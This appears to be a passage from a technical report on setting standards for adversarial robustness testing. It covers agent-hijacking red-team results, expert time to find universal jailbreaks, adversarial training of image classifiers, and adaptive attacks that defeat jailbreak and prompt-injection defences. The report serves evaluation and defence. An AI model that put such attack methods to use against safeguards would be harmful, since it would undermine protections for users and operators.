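To test repetition, CAISI picked five hostile tasks, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and tried each attack 25 times. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The tasks differed greatly in how often they succeeded and how much harm they would do. Stealing many files worked less often than average but would be far worse than sending an unwanted email, so CAISI recommends reporting results for each task separately. A committee could also set larger effort budgets for more harmful tasks.

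A later public competition involved much more total attacker effort. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that every model was successfully attacked at least once. At that budget, a requirement of "no successful attack" would have failed all 13 and given buyers no basis for choosing between them. Success rates were more informative because they differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. A published attack on a strong model can therefore reduce the effort needed to attack several others.

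### Expert hours

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort when one attempt may take a second and another a day of thought. Some testers therefore record how long skilled people take to find an attack that works.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used this measure for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI compared the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase in time. A test that recorded only whether the experts succeeded would not have shown this difference, because they broke both models.

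The Common Criteria table would not capture this difference either, because both times are under a day and score 0. If the experts used only public knowledge, ordinary access and standard equipment, both attacks would get 6 points, all for expertise, and both models would fail at every level. To reach the 10 points needed for AVA_VAN.2, a model would have to withstand an expert for more than two weeks. Either the safeguards on language models are very weak by the security industry's standards, or the table is too coarse for them, and probably both are partly true. A version for language models would need to divide the first day into several steps.

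Measuring effort in hours also has problems. People differ in skill far more than computers differ in speed, and the same team could easily take twice or half as long to break the same model on another occasion. A standard could reduce this noise by requiring several testers who work separately, and by setting their qualifications and hours. If none of them succeeds in 40 hours, the result is only "more than 40 hours", and how much more remains unknown. The testers' tools also matter, because an expert with an automated attack program can do in an hour what used to take a week.

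### Matching the attacker's capability

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets its standard for testing relative to realistic attackers. Developers can sign it to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable ones. Signatories testing a model must be at least as good at drawing out its capabilities as the people who might realistically misuse it in the scenario under study. Their safeguards must also be robust enough against attacks, including jailbreaks and further training of the model.

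Unlike a fixed number of attempts or hours, this requirement rises as attackers improve. If criminals start using automated attack programs, the developer's testers must use them too. It also rules out the weakest tests, in which a developer tries a few old prompts and reports that none worked.

But the Code sets no number of attempts, hours or people, so what it requires depends heavily on which attacker the developer has in mind. One company may assume a lone amateur with a free afternoon, and another a well-funded group with six months and several specialists. On the Common Criteria scale, the amateur scores 0, at the bottom of the lowest band, and the group scores at least 25, which is in the top band. If developers reported a score for each factor of their assumed attacker, along with the number of attempts and expert hours their testers used, the European Commission's AI Office could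 check whether the testing matched that attacker.

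## Choosing the attack used in training

A developer who uses adversarial training has to decide how hard the training attack searches. Each extra step takes computing time, and experiments since 2016 show that one step is sometimes enough. They also show that the name of the training attack is weak evidence of the trained model's robustness, though a standards committee may be tempted to accept a statement such as "trained against PGD at 8/255".

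### Why one step is enough for a linear model

A linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, answers according to the sign of its weighted total, w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. If the correct label is −1, the attacker wants to raise that total. A change δ raises it by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … , and under an L∞ budget each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so no term can exceed ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible rise is therefore

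$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The attacker reaches it by setting every δᵢ to ε times the sign of wᵢ. FGSM does this because the gradient of the loss is w multiplied by a positive number. (For the label +1, all the signs flip.) With weights (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the input by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), and the total rises by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.6. PGD would end at the same point.

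The developer of a linear model doesn't even need to run an attack. For logistic regression, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)}\right)$$

and minimising it is the same as training against the strongest attack the budget allows. Without such training, the model can be very fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made 1.6% errors on ordinary digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

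FGSM training reduced an MNIST neural network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But because a neural network isn't linear, this improvement doesn't show how the network would do against a longer search for adversarial examples.

### A curved loss that misleads a single step

In the worked example at the start of this report, curvature kept FGSM from doing most of the damage it could have done. Curvature can also make FGSM move the input in a direction that helps the classifier. Suppose, as an invented example, that the attacker may change one input value by u, between −0.1 and 0.1, and that this changes the loss by 2u − 600u³. The slope at u = 0 is +2, so FGSM moves to u = +0.1. But the slope turns negative beyond u = 0.033, and at u = +0.1 the loss is lower than it was at the start. The maximum loss is at u = −0.1.

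| Attack | Where it ends | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| PGD from the original input, steps of 0.02 | Back and forth between +0.02 and +0.04 | About +0.04 |
| Random jump of ±0.05, then one step of 0.05 | −0.10 or 0, equally likely | +0.40 or 0 |
| PGD from a random start | −0.10 for one start in three | +0.40 for those starts |

More steps alone don't help much here, because PGD gets stuck at a small local maximum next to the original input. Starting from random points does help, and with ten random starts, the chance that all of them miss the global maximum is under 2%.

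A developer who trained this classifier with FGSM would see a low loss on the attacked inputs and conclude that training was going well.

### Single-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to ImageNet, a large image dataset. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, and replaced half of each batch of 32 pictures with attacked versions. Their main training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label the model considers least likely. They drew a new budget of up to 16 out of 255 for each picture, because models trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

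The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly at ε = 16/255. Both iterated attacks took 20 steps. One pushed pictures toward the least likely label, and the other pushed them away from the correct one.

| Training | No attack | Single step | Iterated, least likely label | Iterated, away from correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4 | 29.5 | 0.7 | 25.9 |
| Single-step | 77.6 | 73.9 | 1.5 | 23.2 |

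Adversarial training made the model almost fully robust to the single-step attack and reduced its accuracy on unmodified inputs by less than one percentage point. But it gave no protection against the iterated attacks, and the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than the ordinary model on one of them.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried iterated attacks during training, but saw no benefit and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

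#### Label leaking

A model trained with FGSM classified 76.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 88.7% of pictures attacked with FGSM at ε = 8/255, so the attack appeared to make the pictures easier to classify.

Kurakin and colleagues call this *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change in a simple, predictable way. It therefore adds a pattern characteristic of pigs to a picture of a pig, and a model that has seen many such patterns can recognise the pattern instead of the animal. The effect disappeared with iterated attacks, whose output is presumably less predictable, and with single-step attacks that don't use the correct label. They therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM and recommend single-step attacks of this kind instead.

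Label leaking can also be too small to notice. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" re-examined the MNIST model of Goodfellow and colleagues and found only 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation. It reports the same effect even when the attack never used the correct label. It also reports that at some small budgets, a step along the gradient lowered the loss, much as in the invented example above. The paper argues that any single-step training can produce the effect. If so, replacing FGSM with an attack that ignores the label wouldn't make a single-step test reliable.

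### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why the ImageNet model looked so good against single steps. Single-step training minimises the loss at the point the attack finds, and there are two ways to make that loss small. The model can become robust, so that no permitted change causes a high loss. Or its loss can become so curved near each picture that the attack no longer finds the harmful changes:

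$$L(\theta,\, x_{\text{FGSM}},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The training procedure never computes the right-hand side, so it can't distinguish between these outcomes. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attack but the errors within the budget remain.

They tested the actual model from the ImageNet experiment, and several measurements point the same way:

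- On an ordinary Inception v3 model, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterated attack could cause. On the trained model it reached 7%.
- The gradients hadn't shrunk. They were larger on average than in the ordinary model (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss wasn't flat around the pictures. The gradients just pointed in unhelpful directions.
- Attacks computed on the trained model were weak even against undefended models. Training had degraded the attack itself as well as the model's response to it.

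Their most telling test added a small random jump before the single step, as in the third row of the table for the invented loss. At ε = 16/256, this raised the trained model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, though the attack still computed only one gradient. An attack that took two gradient steps without the jump produced an error rate of 58.3%. A random first step from the original picture was therefore more useful to the attacker than a first step along the model's gradient.

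Masking also made the white-box attack weaker than the black-box attack, the reverse of the usual order. The plain single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6% when computed with the trained model's own parameters, but the same kind of attack produced 36.3% when computed on a different, undefended model and transferred. More knowledge should never hurt an attacker, so a result like this means that the white-box attack is broken. A white-box test also covers less informed attackers only if the white-box attacker searches competently.

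As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the training attacks from other, fixed models. The model being trained can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own loss. With this method, Inception v3's worst error rate across a series of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. A larger model trained this way ranked first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition that used black-box attacks.

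But these models stayed about as vulnerable as before to white-box iterated attacks, so they could meet a standard only if it is written on the assumption that the parameters stay secret.

### Training with an iterated attack

Mądry and colleagues achieved the robustness that the ImageNet experiment had not achieved, though on much smaller pictures. They replaced every training picture with a PGD-attacked version, starting each attack from a new random point.

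| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Training attack | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2/255 |
| Accuracy, no attack (%) | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| Accuracy under FGSM (%) | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| Accuracy under PGD like the training attack (%) | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy under the strongest PGD they tried (%) | 89.3 (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8 (20 steps) |

Accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, but it didn't collapse. White-box attacks also reduced accuracy more than the same attacks transferred from another copy of the network, as expected when gradients are informative.

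They gave a reason to expect this to last. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around the same picture, it ended at many different points with very similar losses. If nearly every search finds a point about as bad as the worst one, the loss found in a modest number of steps is a fair substitute for the true maximum. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. The evidence is experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

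In the same experiments, FGSM training at large budgets gave no robustness against PGD. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM found nearly the same changes as PGD. Training against PGD also failed for small networks, which gave every picture the same label even though they could learn the task in ordinary training.

### What each step costs

Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch to update the parameters, and a training attack with N steps adds N more. FGSM training therefore takes about twice as much computation per epoch (one pass through the training data) as ordinary training, seven-step PGD about eight times as much, and the 40-step attack used on MNIST about 41 times as much.

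In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured how long each training method took on a single graphics card to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. "Free" training, an earlier shortcut, repeats each batch several times and uses each gradient computation to update both the model's parameters and the attack.

| Training attack | Gradient computations per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
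|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| "Free" | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |

An epoch of PGD training takes 4.1 times as long as an epoch of FGSM training, close to the 4 predicted from the simple count. PGD needs fewer epochs, so the gap in total training time is smaller.

The original code of Mądry and colleagues, run on the same hardware, took nearly 83 hours. Wong and colleagues cut this to minutes mostly by using a different network, a learning rate that rises and then falls during training, and lower-precision arithmetic. Those changes made PGD training about 280 times faster, and reducing the attack from seven steps to one sped training up by a further factor of less than three. Training time is therefore a weak reason for a developer of a small image classifier to avoid iterated training. It matters more on ImageNet,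 where even the single-step method took 12 hours on four cards.

### Near-PGD robustness from a single step

By 2020 most researchers regarded FGSM training as a failure, but Wong and colleagues used it to train robust models by starting the attack's single step from a random point inside the perturbation budget. They tested every model on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using 50-step PGD from 10 random starts.

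| Training attack | No attack (%) | Under PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

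"Fast Is Better Than Free" describes single-step training as "as effective as" PGD training, but the paper's own table doesn't quite support this. Single-step training reached 46.06% robust accuracy, which roughly matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but they tested a different network under a weaker attack. With the same network and training schedule, PGD training scores 4.6 points higher.

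A model trained with a weak attack can still be robust. An exact method can decide, for each MNIST digit, whether any harmful change exists within a budget of 0.1. By this test, the FGSM-trained model was provably correct on 96.8% of digits and the PGD-trained model on 96.7%. A committee that banned single-step training would therefore rule out some robust models.

Three years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had trained a model on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with a single-step attack from a random start, and it kept only 18.0% accuracy against PGD. Wong and colleagues repeated that recipe with ten different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. Accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the seed. Their own version, which starts anywhere inside the budget and takes a longer step, averaged 86.2% with a standard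 deviation under one point.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named *catastrophic overfitting*. A model trained with FGSM is moderately robust for a while, then loses that robustness within an epoch or two.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a model trained against FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Until around epoch 23, PGD caused at most 5% more loss on average than FGSM. Accuracy under PGD then fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested the model only with FGSM would have thought its robustness had doubled.

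Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because it showed the model more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea by forcing every PGD training example onto a corner of the permitted set, where every value moves by exactly ±ε. This removed the variety, yet the model reached 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

They argue instead that the random start makes the change shorter. Part of the random offset points against the step that follows, and clipping removes part of the rest. With a step of 10/255, the average L2 length of the change is about 0.89 times that of plain FGSM, the same as moving every value by about 7/255. The loss curves less over a shorter distance, so a single step is more accurate. They tested this by training with plain FGSM, without a random start, using a step of 7/255. With early stopping, this training reached 45.4%,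 against 45.6% for the random-start method.

This also explains why the random start stops working at larger budgets. It raised the largest budget at which FGSM training succeeds from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. If a committee raised its budget from 8/255 to 10/255, a training method that had worked could no longer provide any robustness.

#### Gradient alignment and a remedy

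To measure how far the loss bends, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\right]$$

The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear inside the budget, because the two gradients then point the same way, and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. In the CIFAR-10 run, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which the collapse occurred.

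They reproduced the collapse even in a network with one layer and four filters (small patterns that the network matches against each part of the picture). One filter had turned into an edge detector that greatly amplified fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In larger networks, they couldn't trace the collapse to individual filters.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the alignment falls below 1. It prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM, which loses much of the time saved by taking one step. Wong and colleagues use a safeguard that needs less computation. At the end of each epoch, they attack one batch of training pictures with five steps of PGD and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. This detects the collapse but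 doesn't prevent it, and the model rescued in the table above had only 71% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Iterated training can also collapse. Two-step PGD and "free" training both did, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM. The ImageNet results were less consistent. Plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but the random-start version collapsed at 6/255. Limited resources prevented repeating the ImageNet runs with different seeds, so this reversal may be chance.

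### Causes and costs in recent work

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to "abnormal" training examples, on which the attack lowers the loss it should raise, as FGSM does on the invented loss above. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and a penalty that discourages them prevents it with negligible extra computation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed model has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. The change FGSM makes to an input would be the trigger,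 which fits well with label leaking.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examines parameters saved every 100 batches during a collapse in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. It attributes the collapse to parameter drift that doesn't show up in the training loss, and reports no consistent warning in the epoch-by-epoch logs. The abnormal examples may still be a warning sign, but a developer would have to check for them specifically.

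These accounts could describe the same event at different levels, since a sharply curved loss, a trigger pattern and a drift in the parameters can occur together. Developers cannot yet use any of these accounts to predict from the training settings alone whether a particular run will collapse.

Remedies for catastrophic overfitting have improved faster than explanations of it. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by strategy, such as adding noise to the attack or adapting its step size. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a method that changes the distance measure used in the training attack as training proceeds. It takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. With a noisy start and an added penalty, the method reaches 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, within half a point of the best single-step methods. Its developers reported these figures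 themselves, but the benchmark uses the same network and protocol for every method.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares many fast methods and finds a similar level of robustness. One variant of random-start FGSM reaches 48.6% under AutoAttack after about half an hour of training. Methods that used more time or memory were not consistently more robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, GradAlign took almost ten hours, the longest of any method, and reached only 17.9%. Some other methods needed up to 21 gigabytes of graphics memory without a matching gain in robustness.

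At the customary CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, a careful developer can now get most of the robustness of training on multi-step attacks with little more computation than single-step training. However, *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) warns that many fast methods can still collapse, and much of the evidence comes from small images.

### What a standard can infer from the training attack

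Suppose a provider's technical documentation states that it trained its classifier "with FGSM at 8/255". Four of the models tested by Wong and colleagues fit that description and completed training. Two kept 44% and 46% accuracy under PGD, and the other two fell to 0%. To distinguish them, the documentation would also have to give the attack's starting point and step size. Even a complete training recipe may not be enough, as the results with ten random seeds show. Evidence of robustness therefore applies only to the set of parameters tested, not to another model trained the same way.

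A statement that a model was "trained with PGD" is better evidence of robustness, but it is not proof. PGD training has a good record under later attacks, and no test can rule out every harmful change to an input, so a committee might reasonably want some assurance about the training process as well. But the name covers training with anywhere from two steps to forty. Two-step training can collapse, and a network that is too small can fail even with forty. A standard that required PGD training would therefore let a developer comply without producing a robust model, and it would also exclude effective methods that need less computation.

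A more useful requirement would make the provider record the training attack in full and then test the finished model with a stronger attack that uses more steps and several random starts. The test should use the exact parameters that customers will receive. Because one epoch of training can destroy a model's robustness, the provider should repeat the test after any further training, including a minor update.

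The provider should also report accuracy under the training attack next to accuracy under the stronger one, because the gap can help distinguish a sound model from a collapsed one. The gap was about four points for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which is normal for a sound model, and nearly 87 points for the collapsed model of Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

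## Choosing the attack used in the test

An assessor who tests the finished model has to work out whether a good score reflects a robust model or a weak attack. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. Published retests show how far a better attack can lower the measured figure and which checks would have exposed the weak tests sooner.

### From 48% to 0% at the same budget

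In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. One defence averages the predictions of several networks trained to disagree about the wrong labels. Its developers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The retest used their code and trained model and changed only the search for adversarial examples.

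| Search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7 |
| A different kind of attack on the survivors | 5 |
| The different attack, repeated | 0 |

Ten steps of ε/10 add up to exactly ε, so an attack that starts at the original picture reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes the same way. That probably explains why larger steps alone removed almost half of the reported accuracy.

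Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference. An assessor who stopped there would have correctly concluded that the attack had converged, and might have certified that the model would score no worse than 10%. But the remaining pictures were still vulnerable to the other attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original, so it doesn't get stuck in the same places. A convergence check can show that a search stopped too early, but not that a different search would also fail.

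### Settings that change the result

#### Steps, step size and restarts

Papers report the number of steps more often than any other setting, but it is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps. With extremely small steps it kept rising for longer, but the final result was no better.

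A standard that asks only for "100 steps" allows a weak test with a badly chosen step size. It would be better to require the step size and evidence that the attack has converged, such as the scores at 100, 200 and 400 steps. The standard should also require evidence that more restarts no longer change the scores, since Tramèr and colleagues report that repeating an attack from new random points can raise its success rate by 10% or more.

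#### The loss function

PGD searches for inputs that increase whatever loss the tester chooses, but the usual loss can fail for numerical reasons. Suppose a network gives the labels "pig", "dog" and "cat" raw scores of 300, 100 and 50. To turn these scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The probability of "pig" is so close to 1 that computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in.

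Dividing all three scores by 100 gives 3, 1 and 0.5. The ranking is the same, so the classifier gives the same answers, but "pig" now has a probability of about 82% and the gradient is usable. So a developer can make a model look robust, perhaps by accident, by scaling up its scores.

Croce and Hein propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale, which they call the difference of logits ratio (a logit is one of these raw scores):

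$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(300 − 100)/(300 − 50) = −0.8, and dividing the scores by 100 does not change it. The loss becomes positive when a wrong label has the highest score.

The choice of loss can greatly change the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests kept 79.7% accuracy when the attack used the ordinary loss and 41.2% when it used a version of the new one. Another model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to zero.

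An attack can also use a loss that optimises for the wrong goal. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with a separate detector for each label, whose developers "seemed to have done everything right" and had designed an attack specifically for it. That attack was meant to raise the scores of all the wrong labels' detectors, but an attacker needs to satisfy only the detector for the label that the classifier gives. A better loss reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another.

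#### Access to the model

According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks designed on a substitute model typically succeed less than half the time. If a developer claims 45% robust accuracy, a test using such an attack will usually produce a higher score, even if the true figure is zero.

An assessor who can't get a model's parameters does better by querying the model itself. Attacks that use only the final label can match gradient attacks if they run until they converge, though this may take very many queries. The query limit that the parties agree on under IEEE 3129 can therefore determine the result of a black-box test.

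### Obfuscated gradients

The remaining setting is how well the attack fits the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year, whose developers all argued that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that the defence's design makes unavoidable. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly, under the threat model each developer had stated.

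They distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, for example because the defence rounds its inputs and a rounding step has no slope.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices while it classifies. A gradient from a single run can be misleading.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as a defence that repeatedly cleans up the picture before classifying it.

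An attacker can overcome each of these by replacing the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, by averaging over many random runs, or by reformulating the search to avoid the long chain. The table compares the accuracy that developers reported with the accuracy that remained after such an attack.

| Defence | Reported (%) | Adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
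| Coarse encoding of colour values | 50 | 0 |
| Coarse encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 |
| Rebuilding the picture from clean patches | Over 60 | 0 |

The developers of the resizing defence had considered a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The coarse encoding made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, which keeps about 47% accuracy under the same budget. The encoding's developers had trained the model against an attack that couldn't follow gradients through the encoding, so the training examples didn't include the changes that would cause the model to fail.

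Athalye and colleagues couldn't push the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model below the level claimed for it. Their failure is some of the best evidence for adversarial training, because the same attackers had just broken most of the alternatives.

### When developers tried adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences and got around all of them with tools that were already well known.

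Many developers had reused an attack that broke somebody else's defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had built attacks so complicated that the parts worked against each other. One team combined four goals in a single loss without weighting them. In another case, the adapted attack did barely better than an attack that ignored the defence, which should have made its developers suspicious. When the retest included the defence's averaging step in the attack, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

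A defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture was only partly broken. The best attack cut its accuracy from 35% to 15%. Training on the reconstructed pictures had made its network slightly robust. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, the attack cut accuracy from 50% to 32%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

The retests have their own bias, since researchers gain more from reporting that a defence failed than from reporting that it held up. But anyone can check a successful attack, and all the development teams acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which never replied.

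### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein argue instead that even careful developers get evaluations wrong because they have to retune the attack for every new defence. They built AutoAttack, a fixed suite that runs four attacks in turn, trying each one only on the pictures that the model still classified correctly after the earlier ones.

1. Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It takes 100 steps.
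2. Auto-PGD with the scale-free loss aims at nine wrong labels in turn, which helps when the ordinary loss gives a useless gradient.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces an error, instead of the greatest loss within the budget. It also tries nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps the ones that help, and stops after 5,000 queries, so it can succeed where gradients are misleading.

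The suite counts a picture as broken if any one of its four attacks succeeds, so a CIFAR-10 picture that survives has been through about 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries. Using several attacks matters because attacks with similar scores may break different pictures. On one model, accuracy was 33.6% under the scale-free attack and 31.2% under FAB, but 29.4% under the whole suite.

The tester has no settings to tune because Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size and Croce and Hein fixed everything else in advance. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a 100-step run, it checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

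Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had published. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the developers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. Most of the models that held up best had used some form of adversarial training. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered accuracy only from the published 47.0% to 44.0%.

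No single attack in AutoAttack would have been enough. In its worst case, the ordinary-loss attack left accuracy 89 points above the best attack's result, while the scale-free attack was never more than 12 points above it. A standard that lets the developer pick one method from a list, as ISO/IEC's draft does, could miss such failures. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposes choosing the attacks in a suite automatically, whereas AutoAttack's were fixed by hand.

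### Warning signs of a weak test

An assessor can check for several results that should be impossible if an attack is working properly, even without knowing how to build a better attack.

- **A single-step attack beats an iterated one.** The iterated attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The ImageNet model trained on single steps showed this sign, and the developers of the coarse colour encoding had the same evidence in their own paper, where accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack and 67% under attacks transferred from another model.
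- **An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy down to guessing.** One of the thirteen teams still reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where every picture can become plain grey, and took its accuracy curve as evidence that the gradients were sound. At 0.031, the retest lowered the model's accuracy from 57% to under 5%.
- **More steps or restarts still lower the score.** The search hasn't converged, and the published figure is too high by an unknown amount.

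Athalye and colleagues add two more checks. Random sampling shouldn't find input changes that cause errors where a gradient attack finds none, and allowing substantially larger changes should produce substantially more errors.

These checks take little effort, and a standard could require all of them in the test report, but passing them proves much less than failing them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat such a list as sufficient proof that gradients were sound. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network and conclude that the checks don't catch every case of gradient obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues had warned of this when they published the list.

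When none of the signs appears and accuracy is still well above zero, someone has to decide when to stop strengthening the attack. For the defence with a detector for each label, Tramèr and colleagues stopped after doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They also noted that the defence and their attack were both simple, which left less room for a hidden mistake. The decision to stop is a judgement, but other experts can read the reasons for it and dispute them.

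### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

Language-model developers often test defences with a fixed collection of old attack prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences tested this way, which were meant to stop jailbreaks and instructions planted in documents. The developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

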